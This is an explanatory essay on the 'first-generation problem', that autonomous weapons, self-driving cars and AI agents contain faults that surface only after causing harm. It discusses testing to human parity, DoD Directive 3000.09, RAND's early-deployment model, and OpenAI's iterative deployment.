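# The first-generation problem: errors in autonomous systems that come to light only after they cause harm

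## What the first-generation problem is and where the name comes from

The first-generation problem is that a new autonomous system will contain errors its makers have not found, and some of those errors will come to light only when they injure or kill someone. An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The name comes from the ethics of military robots, but the same problem arises with self-driving cars and with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer by themselves. In each case, somebody has to decide when, if ever, to use the system among people whom an undiscovered error could harm.

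Lin, Bekey and Abney named the first-generation problem in *Autonomous Military Robotics* (2008), a report they wrote at California Polytechnic State University for the US Office of Naval Research. At the time, Congress wanted one-third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned by 2010 and one-third of ground combat vehicles by 2015. Lin and his colleagues feared that rushing to meet those dates would put badly designed machines into the field. They argued that nobody would know exactly which errors autonomous robots would make, or what harm would follow, until the robots had made them.

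The argument starts from the fact that all technologies have bugs, which makers correct in the next version. This works fairly well for internet software because early mistakes are rarely serious and a patch can follow. An armed robot will have bugs too, but the first sign of one may be a death, which a patch can't undo.

Lin and colleagues favour testing robots before use, but they hold that no amount of testing can certify a robot as free of error, for two reasons. First, test settings may differ greatly from a battlefield, which is unstructured, changes quickly and contains situations that nobody thought of. Second, the robot's program may run to millions of lines of code, written by a team in which nobody knows the whole program, and parts of it may interact in ways that nobody has tested. Software companies run beta tests before a launch, yet users still find new errors afterwards.

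Either reason alone is enough to rule out certifying that a system has no errors. A short program can encounter something on the street that its author never imagined, even if the author understands the code perfectly. Testers cannot run a very large program through every possible use, so it can still go wrong on a test range that copies the battlefield exactly. The argument rules out only a guarantee of zero errors. How many errors remain after a given amount of testing, and how bad they are, has to be calculated separately.

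### Fault, trigger, failure

"Error" and "bug" cover several things that are worth distinguishing. Suppose a small delivery robot carries groceries along a town's pavements, and its program treats every lowered kerb as a pedestrian crossing. That is a *fault*, a flaw in design, code, training or specification, which may lie dormant for a long time. At first, every lowered kerb in the town is at a crossing, so the robot makes ten thousand deliveries without trouble. Then a builder lowers the kerb in front of a new garage. The new kerb is the *trigger*, the condition in the world that turns a dormant fault into wrong behaviour. The robot rolls into the road, and this wrong behaviour is a *failure* even if no car is coming.

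A very small event can trigger these failures. Lin and colleagues mention the North American blackout of summer 2003, in which a single fallen tree set off a cascade of computer-initiated shutdowns that cut power to tens of millions of customers.

They doubt tests because the test ground may not contain the trigger for a fault, and because a fault is hard to find in a large program.

The *operating domain* is the set of places, times, speeds and conditions in which a system is allowed to act. For the delivery robot, it might be the pavements of one town, by day, at walking pace. A narrow domain can keep a system out of the conditions that would trigger a fault. Lin and colleagues discuss a military version, in which combat robots would at first act only in "kill boxes", zones of heavy fighting from which civilians have presumably fled. A robot that cannot tell a fighter from a bystander is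 less dangerous in such a zone, which the army can also use as a training ground.

A *generation* is a system, or a version of it, that is new enough in design or in place of use that past experience is not good evidence that it is reliable. A change much smaller than a new model can be enough. Suppose the grocery company sends its robots, with the same hardware and code, to a second city where half the houses have driveways with lowered kerbs. The ten thousand earlier deliveries are now weak evidence, because they included hardly any of the lowered kerbs that the robots will meet every few metres. Or suppose the company stays in the first city but sends out a software update that detects kerbs by a new method. The robots were running a different program when they made those ten thousand deliveries. In both cases the robot is first-generation again, although the customer at the door would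 notice no difference.

Not every update has this effect. Changing the colour of the robot's lights, for example, leaves its record intact. But it is hard to tell small changes from large ones, because the parts of a big program can affect each other in unexpected ways.

### The circle of evidence

Lin and colleagues face a harder version of the problem when they ask who should decide that a risk is too high. They consider three standards. The first lets each person judge individually, but civilians near a battlefield have not agreed to the risk, and attitudes to risk vary too much from person to person to settle the matter. The second has a decision-maker ask what a fair and informed member of the relevant community would believe, but Lin and colleagues doubt that regulations, or the robot itself, could stand in for that person's judgement in the field. The third requires evidence or expert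 testimony that the risk is real and unacceptable. They find only this last, objective standard plausible for military robots, and note that it is also the one most often defended in law and practice.

An objective judgement that a risk is unacceptable needs evidence. For a new kind of robot, the convincing evidence would be a record of the harm it does, which exists only after someone has fielded the robot and people have suffered. The judgement therefore comes too late for the people it might have protected. In the paper's words, "How else could we obtain convincing objective evidence?" An earlier passage describes the same problem as a moral bind: deploying a military robot with no idea of its risk to civilians is unjustifiable, yet it may take "the first deaths" to find out what the risk is.

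When Lin and colleagues discuss software patches, "first generation" means the first version of a machine, while in the circle it means the people who endure that version. The two meanings are connected because the first machines' faults come to light by harming the people who live or fight beside them.

Lin and colleagues consider a robot that acts alone while a distant operator watches, ready to disable it. The operator has a reason to press the stop switch only after something has gone wrong, so the switch can't prevent the first failure. But this argument is too pessimistic about later failures, because the switch can keep one accident from being followed by more. It can also end a slow failure before it does much damage, though it is useless when the whole event is over in a second or two.

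The circular reasoning is weakest where it equates evidence with harm. A failure that injures nobody is also evidence, and so is an accident with a similar machine in another country. Lin and colleagues rely on harmless failures themselves, since their solution is long testing in places without people. The reasoning applies fully only to faults whose triggers appear in no test and no near miss, and for these, an injury may well be the first sign.

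### The gun at Lohatla

Lin and colleagues cite an accident in South Africa in October 2007. They describe it as the malfunction of a "semi-autonomous robotic cannon" that killed nine soldiers and wounded 14, and they call it naive to think that such accidents will not happen again. The accident fits the first-generation problem less neatly than their two brief mentions suggest.

As minister of defence, Lekota (2007) gave parliament the official account in *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka*. On the morning of 12 October, eight twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft guns stood in a row, 20 metres apart, at the army's training centre at Lohatla in the Northern Cape. The crews were firing live ammunition at ground targets up to two kilometres away. The gun at the far right had a stoppage, and technicians repaired it while the other guns kept firing, which is normal drill. When its crew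 resumed, the gun swung left until it pointed down the row, and one barrel fired a burst of 15 to 20 shells in under a second. The burst killed nine soldiers and injured 15. Two days earlier, another battery had done the same exercise, and all eight guns had fired without trouble, at 500 to 800 rounds each, or at least 4,000 in total.

The first public explanation was a computer fault. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, wrote the next day that the gun had fired hundreds of shells while turning full circle, and that an officer could not shut it down because a "computer gremlin" had taken over. ITWeb, a South African technology news site, reported that the defence force was investigating a possible software glitch. It also quoted Richard Young, an engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to the army's air defence artillery in the 1990s. Young said he had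 seen a gun go out of control several times during trials and could not believe the fault was purely mechanical. Within a week, The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) repeated the software theory for readers abroad, along with a rival theory that there had been a small explosion.

The army's board of inquiry came to a different conclusion. The minister announced on 25 January 2008 that the board had found a broken mechanical connection on gun 124, between the selector lever of the hand-motor actuator and the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun from side to side (Semono, 2008, *Lekota*). The police investigated separately. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reported that both inquiries attributed the accident to a mechanical error, cleared the software and found no human negligence.

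The board's findings on the other guns may matter more than its findings on gun 124. Of the army's 48 guns of this type, ten had sheared pins, so at least nine guns besides gun 124 had what looks like the same fault, and it had hurt nobody. A pin had also failed on a similar gun in another country. According to Lekota, the manufacturer had not reported that failure to South Africa or supplied information on how to correct it. Evidence of the fault existed before the nine deaths, abroad and perhaps inside the army's own guns, but it did not reach the people who needed it, so the circle of evidence was not the obstacle in this case.

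The Lohatla case is also a poor example of autonomy. The gun can track and fire at aircraft without human help, but Lekota told parliament that the crews had set all eight guns to manual that day, which meant aiming at the target and then clamping the barrel in place. A gun in this mode does not select its own actions. Although the case is good evidence that a fault can stay hidden through thousands of rounds, it is weak evidence about what autonomous weapons in particular will do.

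After the finding, Engelbrecht reported, Young said he was sure there had been negligence. According to his information, the gun's end-stops were not in place. These keep a gun from swinging outside a set arc and would also have cut its electrical and hydraulic systems. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, later asked in Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha report* why the static safety pins meant to limit the gun's field of fire had not held it. The board could be right about the broken part and still not have explained why nothing stopped the gun once it began to turn.

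Outsiders have had little to check this against. The ministry said in January 2008 that it was unlikely to release the full report, according to Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008), and Groenewald was still asking for it under a later minister, Lindiwe Sisulu. Accounts disagree even on how many shots were fired and how quickly. Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007) reports that the 15 to 20 shots left one barrel in an eighth of a second, while Engelbrecht reports eight shells in two seconds. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so only Engelbrecht's version is physically possible.

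Lohatla shows only that people may misread the cause of a failure even after it has done harm. If the army had trusted the early reports and rewritten the gun's software, ten guns would still have had sheared pins. Lin and colleagues published eleven months after the inquiry's finding but still listed the gun among the failures of military robots, citing a 2007 report and omitting the inquiry, though they did not blame software. They were more cautious about the armed SWORDS robots in Iraq. Early reports in April 2008 claimed that these robots had aimed their guns at friendly soldiers without a command, and later reports denied it. Lin and colleagues concluded that the full story had not yet come out.

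### Three answers

People who accept that some faults will appear only in use still disagree about what to do. Lin and colleagues would test a robot at length, away from people, until its mistakes are on average no worse than those of a typical human soldier. Others would field a system early and correct it as they learn, arguing that use reveals faults that tests miss and that delay also harms people. Still others would limit the system to a narrow operating domain, and would not field it at all where a single failure could do more harm than any later correction could justify.

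## The case for testing until the system is no worse than a human

Under the standard of *human parity*, an operator may field an autonomous system once it does no more harm on average than a person doing the same task. The argument for this standard is that armies already field soldiers who make mistakes, some of which kill civilians. When a commander needs a street patrolled, the alternative to a robot is a soldier, so rejecting a robot that errs less often means accepting more civilian deaths. The robot's makers can find out whether it meets the standard by testing it where it can hurt nobody.

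Lin and colleagues defend this view. They want a machine that breaks the laws of war less often than people do, but they don't require it to always choose rightly, since no soldier does. Given how many war crimes people commit, they consider this "a low standard to satisfy", though an important one.

### The testing programme

Robots must first go through long, realistic and varied trials in artificial settings with no people in them. The tests then get harder, and a robot must pass each one before it is deployed. Civilians come near it only at the end, after a safety inspection. The army may field the robot as soon as the results indicate that it performs as well as a typical soldier. If it can't reach that level, Lin and colleagues write, fielding it may be immoral.

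Suppose the robot is meant to patrol a town. Testers might first place it on an empty range with dummies that stand still in daylight, some with rifles and some without. Later tests could use moving dummies in dimmer light, including a child-sized one pointing an ice-cream cone, a case that the roboticist Noel Sharkey raised as a critic of such weapons. Testers can learn about the robot's errors from each dummy it wrongly shoots, without anyone being killed.

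Testing until the system is no worse than a human only partly solves the problem that convincing evidence of harm exists only after the harm, because testing still cannot rule out every error. Lin and colleagues claim only "effective rational confidence" that a robot would make fewer mistakes than people do in similar situations, which is a claim about its error rate. Whether any feasible amount of testing can establish such a rate is a separate, statistical question.

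Armies also have a selfish reason to test. In *Should We Turn the Robots Loose?*, Hilliker (2010), a US Navy officer, expects the public to react far more strongly to a wrongful killing by a robot than to one by a soldier. He is certain that an autonomous lethal robot "will eventually kill the wrong guy", and he advises planners to use such robots only where saving their own troops matters more than the damage such a killing would do to the campaign. Lin and colleagues also fear a public backlash if robots arrive suddenly and fail badly early on. They call long testing and a gradual rollout a "moral minimum".

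The programme doesn't establish how often a typical soldier errs in the same situations, and without that figure nobody can tell whether a robot errs more. Testers could send soldiers through the same course, but soldiers who know that the figures are dummies aren't frightened, and fear is one reason soldiers shoot too early. The course would probably make soldiers look better than they are in combat, which would at least set the standard for robots too high rather than too low.

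### Why a robot might pass

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has argued at greatest length that robots could eventually meet this standard. He gives six reasons in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*. A robot doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure what it is looking at. It also feels no fear or anger. Its sensors may come to see through smoke and walls, and it can combine reports from many sources faster than a person can. It can avoid "scenario fulfilment", the habit of people under stress of fitting new information to what they already expect. Finally, a robot working beside soldiers could record and report their crimes, and its presence alone might prevent some.

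For evidence about soldiers, Arkin cites a 2006 survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office of soldiers and marines deployed in Iraq. About 10% reported mistreating civilians, which meant hitting or kicking someone or damaging property unnecessarily. Only 47% of soldiers and 38% of marines agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect, and 17% thought all civilians should count as insurgents. 45% of soldiers and 60% of marines did not agree that they would report a comrade who had injured or killed an innocent civilian. Respondents with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely to mistreat civilians as those with low levels.

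Arkin's argument is much stronger on atrocities than on errors. These figures are good evidence that anger leads soldiers to abuse civilians, and a robot has no anger. But they measure misconduct and attitudes, not the number of civilians soldiers kill by mistake per patrol, which a parity test would compare. First-generation faults are mistakes rather than crimes. A robot without anger can still mistake a shepherd's staff for a rifle, and Arkin himself lists telling fighters from civilians among the "daunting problems remaining".

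One of Arkin's own examples shows how hard it can be to separate human error from machine error. In 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. Arkin cites the case as a human failing, with scenario fulfilment as a partial cause. Hilliker cites it as a failure of automation. In his account, the ship's Aegis combat system classed the airliner as an F-14 fighter and recommended firing, and the crew agreed because they trusted the machine. Anybody who compares human and machine error rates has to decide whether to count those deaths as human or machine error.

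An army could also lose the robot's main advantage by making it protect itself, because it might then shoot first for some of the same reasons a soldier does. Lin and colleagues point out that a military robot may cost anywhere from $100,000 to millions of dollars, and that its owners may want it to defend itself and avoid capture.

Arkin's laboratory has built a prototype of the restraint he has in mind, an "ethical governor" that he describes in his chapter for the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA, 2017). The software checks each proposed attack and lets the robot fire only if the attack breaks no prohibition in the laws of war or the rules of engagement, and a human commander has set an obligation that calls for it. But the governor depends on what the sensors report. If the robot has classed a child as a fighter, the governor will find no rule against shooting. In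 2017 Arkin thought that the battlefield use of such technology was likely "a decade or two away".

In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin supports a moratorium until the technology meets international standards, followed by a careful, graded introduction. But if robots ever come to obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, he thinks there may be a moral duty to use them. He compares this with Human Rights Watch's position that armies attacking targets in cities have a duty to use precision-guided bombs. Comparing robots with soldiers would therefore count against withholding robots that perform better, as well as justify withholding those that perform worse.

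### What the Pentagon requires

The US Department of Defense adopted much of the testing programme in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012, revised 2023). The 2012 version requires developers to check a weapon's hardware and software rigorously, test the whole system in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and look for unanticipated behaviour that emerges only in complex surroundings.

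Because software updates can introduce new faults, the 2012 rules require developers to retest the software if they change anything after the first round of operational tests, to make sure that the safety features still work. Developers must also identify any new mode the weapon can enter and test how it behaves in that mode. After large changes, the whole system may need further operational tests.

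Under the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), senior officials must then approve the weapon twice, once before formal development and once before fielding. Both approvals require the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The under secretary for research and engineering must also approve development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must also approve fielding. A modified weapon is in effect a new generation and needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or likely countermeasures differ so much from the approved version's that the earlier approval does not cover it.

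The revision also made a smaller change. The department wrote in 2012 that testing and training "will ensure" that weapons work as anticipated, but in 2023 that they "will provide sufficient confidence" of this. The later wording is closer to what testing can deliver, and to what Lin and colleagues claimed for it.

In the 2012 text, the Department of Defense wanted reliability tested "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement", meaning an attack on something the operators did not mean to hit. It did not make human parity the point at which testing could stop. In 2023 it gave the under secretary for research and engineering the job of overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. A threshold that rises with the possible damage is better than parity in one way, because officials can demand more of a missile battery than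 of a sentry gun. But it gives outsiders much less to check, because "sufficient" means whatever the reviewers accept, whereas a claim that a robot errs less often than a soldier can turn out to be false.

Arkin thought in 2013 that the directive amounted to a "quasi-moratorium" on some kinds of lethal robot. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the review as extremely rigorous but finds that the directive bans no autonomous weapon and does not require a human "in the loop", approving each attack. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, likewise find that the department relies mainly on careful design and testing, and avoids the word "control" because it could imply constant human input. The directive's text supports these two readings better than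 Arkin's, since a developer who passes the tests and the review may field the weapon.

The Department of Defense exempts semi-autonomous weapons from the senior review, along with supervised systems that defend bases, ships and vehicles by firing at objects such as incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber weapons. Under the 2012 version, the deputy secretary of defense could also waive most of the review's requirements in cases of urgent military need, but not the legal review.

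There is no public record of the review approving or rejecting a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 Congressional Research Service finding that no weapon was known to have gone through the review. At a briefing in January 2023, a Pentagon official would not comment on individual weapons. Perhaps the services had submitted none because the exemptions covered what they wanted to build, or perhaps the reviews were secret. Either way, the directive is evidence that the Pentagon accepts the argument for long testing, but it provides very little evidence that such testing works.

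The rules also depend on the people who enforce them. The Department of Defense relies heavily on its director of operational test and evaluation, whose office is separate from the services that buy the weapons. The director approves test plans for the largest programmes, judges whether the tests were realistic enough, and sets standards for collecting data after fielding. In a memorandum of May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, about half its former size, saying that some of its functions were redundant. He did not change its duties under the directive.

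### What an average leaves out

Suppose soldiers wrongly kill ten civilians in every 1,000 patrols, and robots would wrongly kill eight. The robots pass the parity test. But robots make different mistakes from soldiers, so the eight may not all be among the ten. If only two people would have died either way, switching to robots saves eight people and kills six who would otherwise have lived.

This means that someone should check who the six are, but it does not show that the army should keep the soldiers, because then the other eight would die, and they haven't agreed to anything either. The six might be mostly children, because the sensors handle small bodies badly, or farmers, who carry long tools. The average would not show this. Lin and colleagues do include the affected population among their factors for judging a risk, and they ask whether robots would pose any special harm to civilians,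 but their stopping rule does not use the answer. A better rule would require parity for each group that testers can identify, though every extra group means more testing.

Parity also concerns the rate of harm, but the total depends on how often the army uses the robots. If robots spare soldiers' lives, commanders may send 1,500 patrols where they used to send 1,000. At eight deaths per 1,000, that makes twelve deaths instead of ten, even though each patrol is safer. To keep the total at ten, the robots would need a rate below 6.7 per 1,000. Lin and colleagues discuss the broader worry that robots will make it easier to go to war. They answer that the same reasoning would condemn better battlefield medicine. That is a fair answer to someone who wants to ban robots for this reason, but it doesn't change the arithmetic. An army that justifies its robots by the civilians they save ought to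 count the deaths from all its patrols.

The severity of each mistake also matters. Lin and colleagues distinguish how likely a harm is from how serious it is, and hold that robots must pose no more serious a risk to civilians than soldiers ordinarily do. This is stricter than comparing averages. A soldier's misjudgment is usually his own, whereas a fault in a robot's program is present in every copy, so a whole fleet that meets the same trigger could cause eight deaths in one afternoon. The annual average would be the same if those deaths were spread over the year.

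### People who have not agreed to the risk

Lin and colleagues accept that civilians near a battlefield have not consented to the robots, but reply that the laws of war do not require their consent. Those laws forbid an army to target civilians and oblige it to try to minimise incidental harm to them, but they give civilians no right to know how large the risk is. Enemy fighters have no such right either, and an army's own soldiers have no right to safety from its weapons. Describing the danger in detail to enemy civilians might even look like terrorism. Lin and colleagues therefore argue that the morality of fielding a robot cannot depend on informed consent.

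This reply shows that robots are no worse than artillery in this respect, but not that the risk is fair, since the law can permit things that are wrong. It is also hard to reconcile with the parity standard. An army that must try to minimise harm to civilians cannot stop at parity if another six months of testing, or a first use in a zone that civilians have left, would reduce the harm further and the army could bear the delay or restriction. The reply also works only in wartime, since the laws of war don't apply to a pedestrian who crosses in front of a self-driving car.

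Ibo van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, has proposed an alternative to individual consent. In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2016), he argues that introducing a technology that people have little experience with is an experiment on society, because some of its risks become known only in use. He adapts the ethics of medical research into 16 conditions for such an experiment, many of which concern harm. There must be no other reasonable way to gain the knowledge, and those in charge must have reason to expect a benefit to society. They must also contain the risks, monitor what happens, expand the experiment deliberately, and be able and willing to change or stop it.

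Other conditions concern the people exposed, who should know about the experiment, have some influence over it and be able to withdraw. A democratically legitimate body should approve the experiment, and vulnerable people should get extra protection or be left out. Van de Poel also wants hazards and benefits to be distributed fairly, and wants those in charge to reverse any harm or, if they can't, compensate for it.

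The 2008 programme meets the conditions about harm fairly well, because long trials without people exhaust the other ways of learning first and the staged tests enlarge the experiment step by step. It does badly on the rest, because civilians in a war zone cannot withdraw from the experiment or influence it. The three officials who approve a weapon under Directive 3000.09 serve an elected government, but the people at risk did not elect it. Most of these conditions can be met on a city street, because a council can approve a trial, publish its results and end it. Van de Poel's framework therefore helps most outside war, where the reply from the laws of war is no help.

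He also requires a clear division of responsibility for running and stopping the experiment, and the philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that nobody could bear that responsibility for autonomous weapons. If such a robot committed a war crime, neither the programmer nor the commander nor the robot could fairly be blamed, so Sparrow concluded that using it would be immoral. Lin and colleagues reply that a robot is a tool, because it chooses only the means to ends that other people set, and that a commander answers for his choice of tools. They make exceptions for deliberate misprogramming and for faulty manufacture that the commander did not know about, and they allow that a manufacturer or procurement officer may be to blame if poor testing let a design problem through. Sparrow's later paper, *Robots and Respect*, concedes that the theoretical case for calling these weapons evil in themselves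 is weaker than critics have sometimes claimed, but still supports a demand for prohibition. The reply to his original objection works when a robot does what its commander could expect, but it works badly for the typical first-generation fault, an honest programming error that survives thorough testing. None of the exceptions clearly covers such an error, so the blame falls on a commander who had no way of knowing about it.

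## The case for fielding early and learning from use

Long testing also does harm, because people go on making the old mistakes while engineers search for the new ones. This harm is easy to count on the roads. *Building Scientific Consensus on the Crash Safety Performance of Automated Driving Systems*, a paper by Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues at the self-driving car company Waymo, reports that Americans drove 3.3 trillion miles in 2024 and 39,345 people died, about 108 a day. If machines had done all that driving and killed a tenth fewer people, nearly 4,000 more people would have survived. A regulator who keeps such machines off the road for another year of tests therefore also lets people die, although nobody can identify the people the machines would have saved.

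Mark Rosekind, then the chief US road-safety regulator, made this argument in a 2016 speech, asking, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?" (quoted in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives*, 2017). Researchers still make it. A study in JAMA Surgery, reported by Carmody (2026), estimates that switching to self-driving cars might prevent as many as one million injuries in the United States over the next decade.

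### The RAND model

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves calculated the cost of waiting in RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017). RAND is an American policy research institute. Their model is simple at its core. Let *M* be the miles that everyone drives in a year, *s* the share of those miles that machines drive, *h* the death rate per mile of human drivers, and *a* the death rate of the machines. Then:

deaths in a year = *M* × [(1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *a*]

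The share *s* grows as people buy self-driving cars, and the rate *a* falls from its level at launch as the cars improve. The model's user chooses how fast each changes, and also whether human driving gets safer, whether self-driving cars make people travel more, and whether cars already on the road can receive improvements. Kalra and Groves (2017) explain in *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* that the model calculates the deaths that follow from these assumptions and doesn't predict any of the assumptions themselves.

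Kalra and Groves compared a rule that lets autonomous cars go on sale when they are 10% safer than the average human driver with rules that require them to be 75% or 90% safer. They modeled 500 possible futures. The 10% rule saved more lives in the short term in nearly all of them, and in the long term in every one. It could save thousands more lives over 15 years and possibly hundreds of thousands more over 30, according to Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017).

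RAND describes two of these futures in detail. In one, cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, are about 90% safer by 2035, and drive 80% of all miles 40 years after launch. They save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which go on sale in 2040. People buy them faster, so they drive 80% of all miles after 30 years, but they save only 580,000 lives by 2070.

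Some of the inputs are out of date. Nobody could buy such a car in 2020, and in December 2025 Scanlon and colleagues wrote that fully self-driving vehicles still ran mainly in commercial fleets. This doesn't refute the model, which makes no predictions, but the scenario behind its figure of 1.1 million lives can no longer happen. Kalra's husband was president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, when the study came out. RAND disclosed this and stated that he had no influence on the work, which went through peer review.

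### A worked example

A simpler calculation makes it easier to see which assumptions matter. Suppose drivers in a country cover 3 trillion miles a year and kill 1.2 people per 100 million miles, roughly the American rate. They would kill 36,000 people a year, or 360,000 a decade. The number of lives that machines save in a decade is 360,000, times the share of miles they drive, times the fraction by which their death rate per mile is lower than that of human drivers.

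If the cars go on sale now, they start out 10% safer and drive 10% of all miles in the first decade, 30% in the second and 60% in the third. If regulators wait 20 years, testing alone makes the cars 90% safer by the time they go on sale. Buyers trust these cars more, so the cars drive 20% of all miles in their first decade.

| Policy | Years 1–10 | Years 11–20 | Years 21–30 | Lives saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
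| Sell now; use speeds improvement | 10% safer: 3,600 | 50% safer: 54,000 | 90% safer: 194,400 | 252,000 |
| Sell now; cars improve only as fast as testing allows | 10% safer: 3,600 | 30% safer: 32,400 | 90% safer: 194,400 | 230,400 |
| Sell now; cars never improve | 10% safer: 3,600 | 10% safer: 10,800 | 10% safer: 21,600 | 36,000 |
| Wait 20 years | 0 | 0 | 90% safer: 64,800 | 64,800 |

Kalra and Groves emphasize that cars improve through use, since more miles bring more unusual situations that can reveal faults. But even if makers learned nothing from use that they wouldn't learn from testing, selling early would still save 230,400 lives, compared with 64,800 for waiting. Most of the advantage comes from the head start in sales, which puts far more safe cars on the road in the third decade. RAND likewise calls time the most important factor.

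Waiting would save more lives only if early sale held back improvement. Cars that never got beyond 10% safer would save 36,000 lives, fewer than waiting would. With these numbers, the two choices break even if the cars stall at 18% safer. Improvement could stall if makers cut back on testing once the cars were selling well, or if the cars already sold had sensors too poor to benefit from better software.

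Early sale's long-term advantage in all 500 futures is therefore less impressive than it sounds. If the cars are safer than human drivers from the first day and only get better, every mile they take over saves lives on average, so delay at best does little harm. RAND says early and late sale would have nearly equal results if the cars improved quickly without wide use, but considers this implausible. That was a reasonable judgement in 2017, because developers had only small fleets with safety drivers at the wheel.

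The example also assumes that human driving won't get safer, which makes self-driving cars look better by comparison. The American traffic death rate fell from 3.35 per 100 million miles in 1976 to 1.20 in 2024, almost entirely without self-driving cars. If automatic braking and similar aids keep pushing it down, there will be fewer deaths for self-driving cars to prevent, and delaying them will do less harm.

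### When the launch rate is unknown

Kalra and Groves let the user enter the death rate at launch, though nobody knows what it would be. "No one yet knows how we will demonstrate that level of safety," Kalra said in Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Cars Could Save Lives Even Before They're Perfected, Report Says*. Earlier research had found that road tests would take decades to prove it.

A mistake about this rate barely changes the total. Suppose the cars in the example are 30% deadlier than human drivers for the first decade, after which the makers fix the faults and the cars improve as planned. They kill 10,800 more people than human drivers would have on the same miles, but selling early still saves 237,600 lives over the 30 years. Even if the cars were six times as deadly as human drivers for ten years and caused 180,000 extra deaths, selling early would still result in slightly fewer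 deaths overall.

No regulator would accept that, and hardly anybody would buy the car. The requirement that cars be safer than people at launch therefore can't be justified by counting total deaths. It separately protects the people who share the road with the first cars, much like the standard of human parity for military robots, and it works only if someone can check that the cars meet it. Kalra's comparison with new drivers would support a lower standard than her 10% rule. She points out that society lets them on the road at a fairly low standard because they need practice to become good. New drivers are worse than average, but they don't all share one faulty program, as a fleet of cars might. According to Transport Topics, the RAND calculations also leave out hackers, who might exploit one such fault in many cars at once.

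Companies can announce their own figures for the rate, which nobody can measure independently. Bailey and Erickson (2019), in *Selling AI*, report that after a fatal crash in California, Tesla claimed that about 900,000 of the world's 1.25 million annual road deaths would not happen if every car were as safe as a Tesla. That claim compares fairly new and expensive cars with all the vehicles on the world's roads, including old lorries and motorcycles. Bailey and Erickson also object that such claims limit the debate to deaths, when people should be discussing these cars' other benefits and the policies that should govern them.

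This is a good objection to Tesla's arithmetic, but not to the argument that waiting kills people. Harvey Rosenfield, the founder of the American group Consumer Watchdog, also fails to answer that argument when he calls the infallibility of machines a fallacy, because Kalra and Groves assume that early self-driving cars will cause many crashes. His stronger objection is that mixing self-driving and ordinary cars creates new risks, which could make the self-driving cars less safe at launch than tests suggest.

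### When the public turns against the cars

Groves himself worried that if the public were not ready for deaths, "the whole technology would get put on ice for 20 years". If a backlash in the example took the cars off the road after the first decade and kept them off for the other two, selling early would save only 3,600 lives. But the backlash would have to be more than about 75% likely before waiting could be expected to save more lives, even if nearly perfect cars carried no risk of a backlash.

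Some evidence suggests that people forgive machines less readily than they forgive other people. *Robots are the future, and we don't trust them* (Maxwell, 2018) describes an experiment at the University of Wisconsin in which students forecast the scheduling of hospital rooms with advice from either a computer or a human specialist. After both advisers began to make bad predictions, the students stopped listening to the computer much sooner. But ignoring a computer's advice is a much milder reaction than demanding a ban. When an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in 2018, Uber took its cars off the road, but it resumed testing in Pittsburgh that December. The same month, Waymo opened a ride service to a limited group of customers in Arizona, where Uber's cars were still grounded. The death delayed one company by months, far less than 20 years, though a hundred deaths in a week might have had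 a different effect.

Kalra and Groves softened their conclusion because of this danger. They wrote that requiring cars to be only 10% safer might be too permissive, given what society expects of machines, and that "a middle ground" might save the most lives. But they compared 10% only with 75% and 90%, so their results can't show where that middle ground lies, and a regulator could accept them all and still require cars to be 30% safer.

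### Who dies early and who lives later

Another objection is that someone killed by a badly programmed early car gains nothing from the software update that later saves other people.

The strength of this argument depends on how safe the cars are at launch. If they are 10% safer than human drivers, the people around them in the first decade benefit as a group, since 3,600 fewer of them die in the example. As with the robot patrols, some individuals will still die who would otherwise have lived, but no group is put at greater risk to make a later one safer. If the cars are worse than human drivers at first, the early victims are harmed for everyone else's benefit, and the large number of lives saved later does not make that fair to them.

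Airbags are a partial precedent. Early designs sometimes endangered people who sat too close or in the wrong position, and engineers changed the designs in response. Scanlon and colleagues cite estimates that airbags had killed 320 people by the start of 2009 and that frontal airbags saved 50,457 between 1975 and 2017. Hardly anyone now thinks carmakers should have waited. But airbags mostly endanger people inside the car, who are also the ones they protect, while a self-driving car can kill a pedestrian who never chose to be near one.

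### OpenAI's iterative deployment

With its AI models, OpenAI follows a similar doctrine, which it calls *iterative deployment*. It releases a model, watches what happens in use, and applies the lessons to the next one.

OpenAI initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it feared malicious uses. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company then expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in one jump. On that view, the only way to prepare was to treat current systems as if they were more dangerous than they were. OpenAI now expects a series of gradually more useful systems, and on this view the way to make the next one safe is "to learn from the current system". It therefore claims that "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

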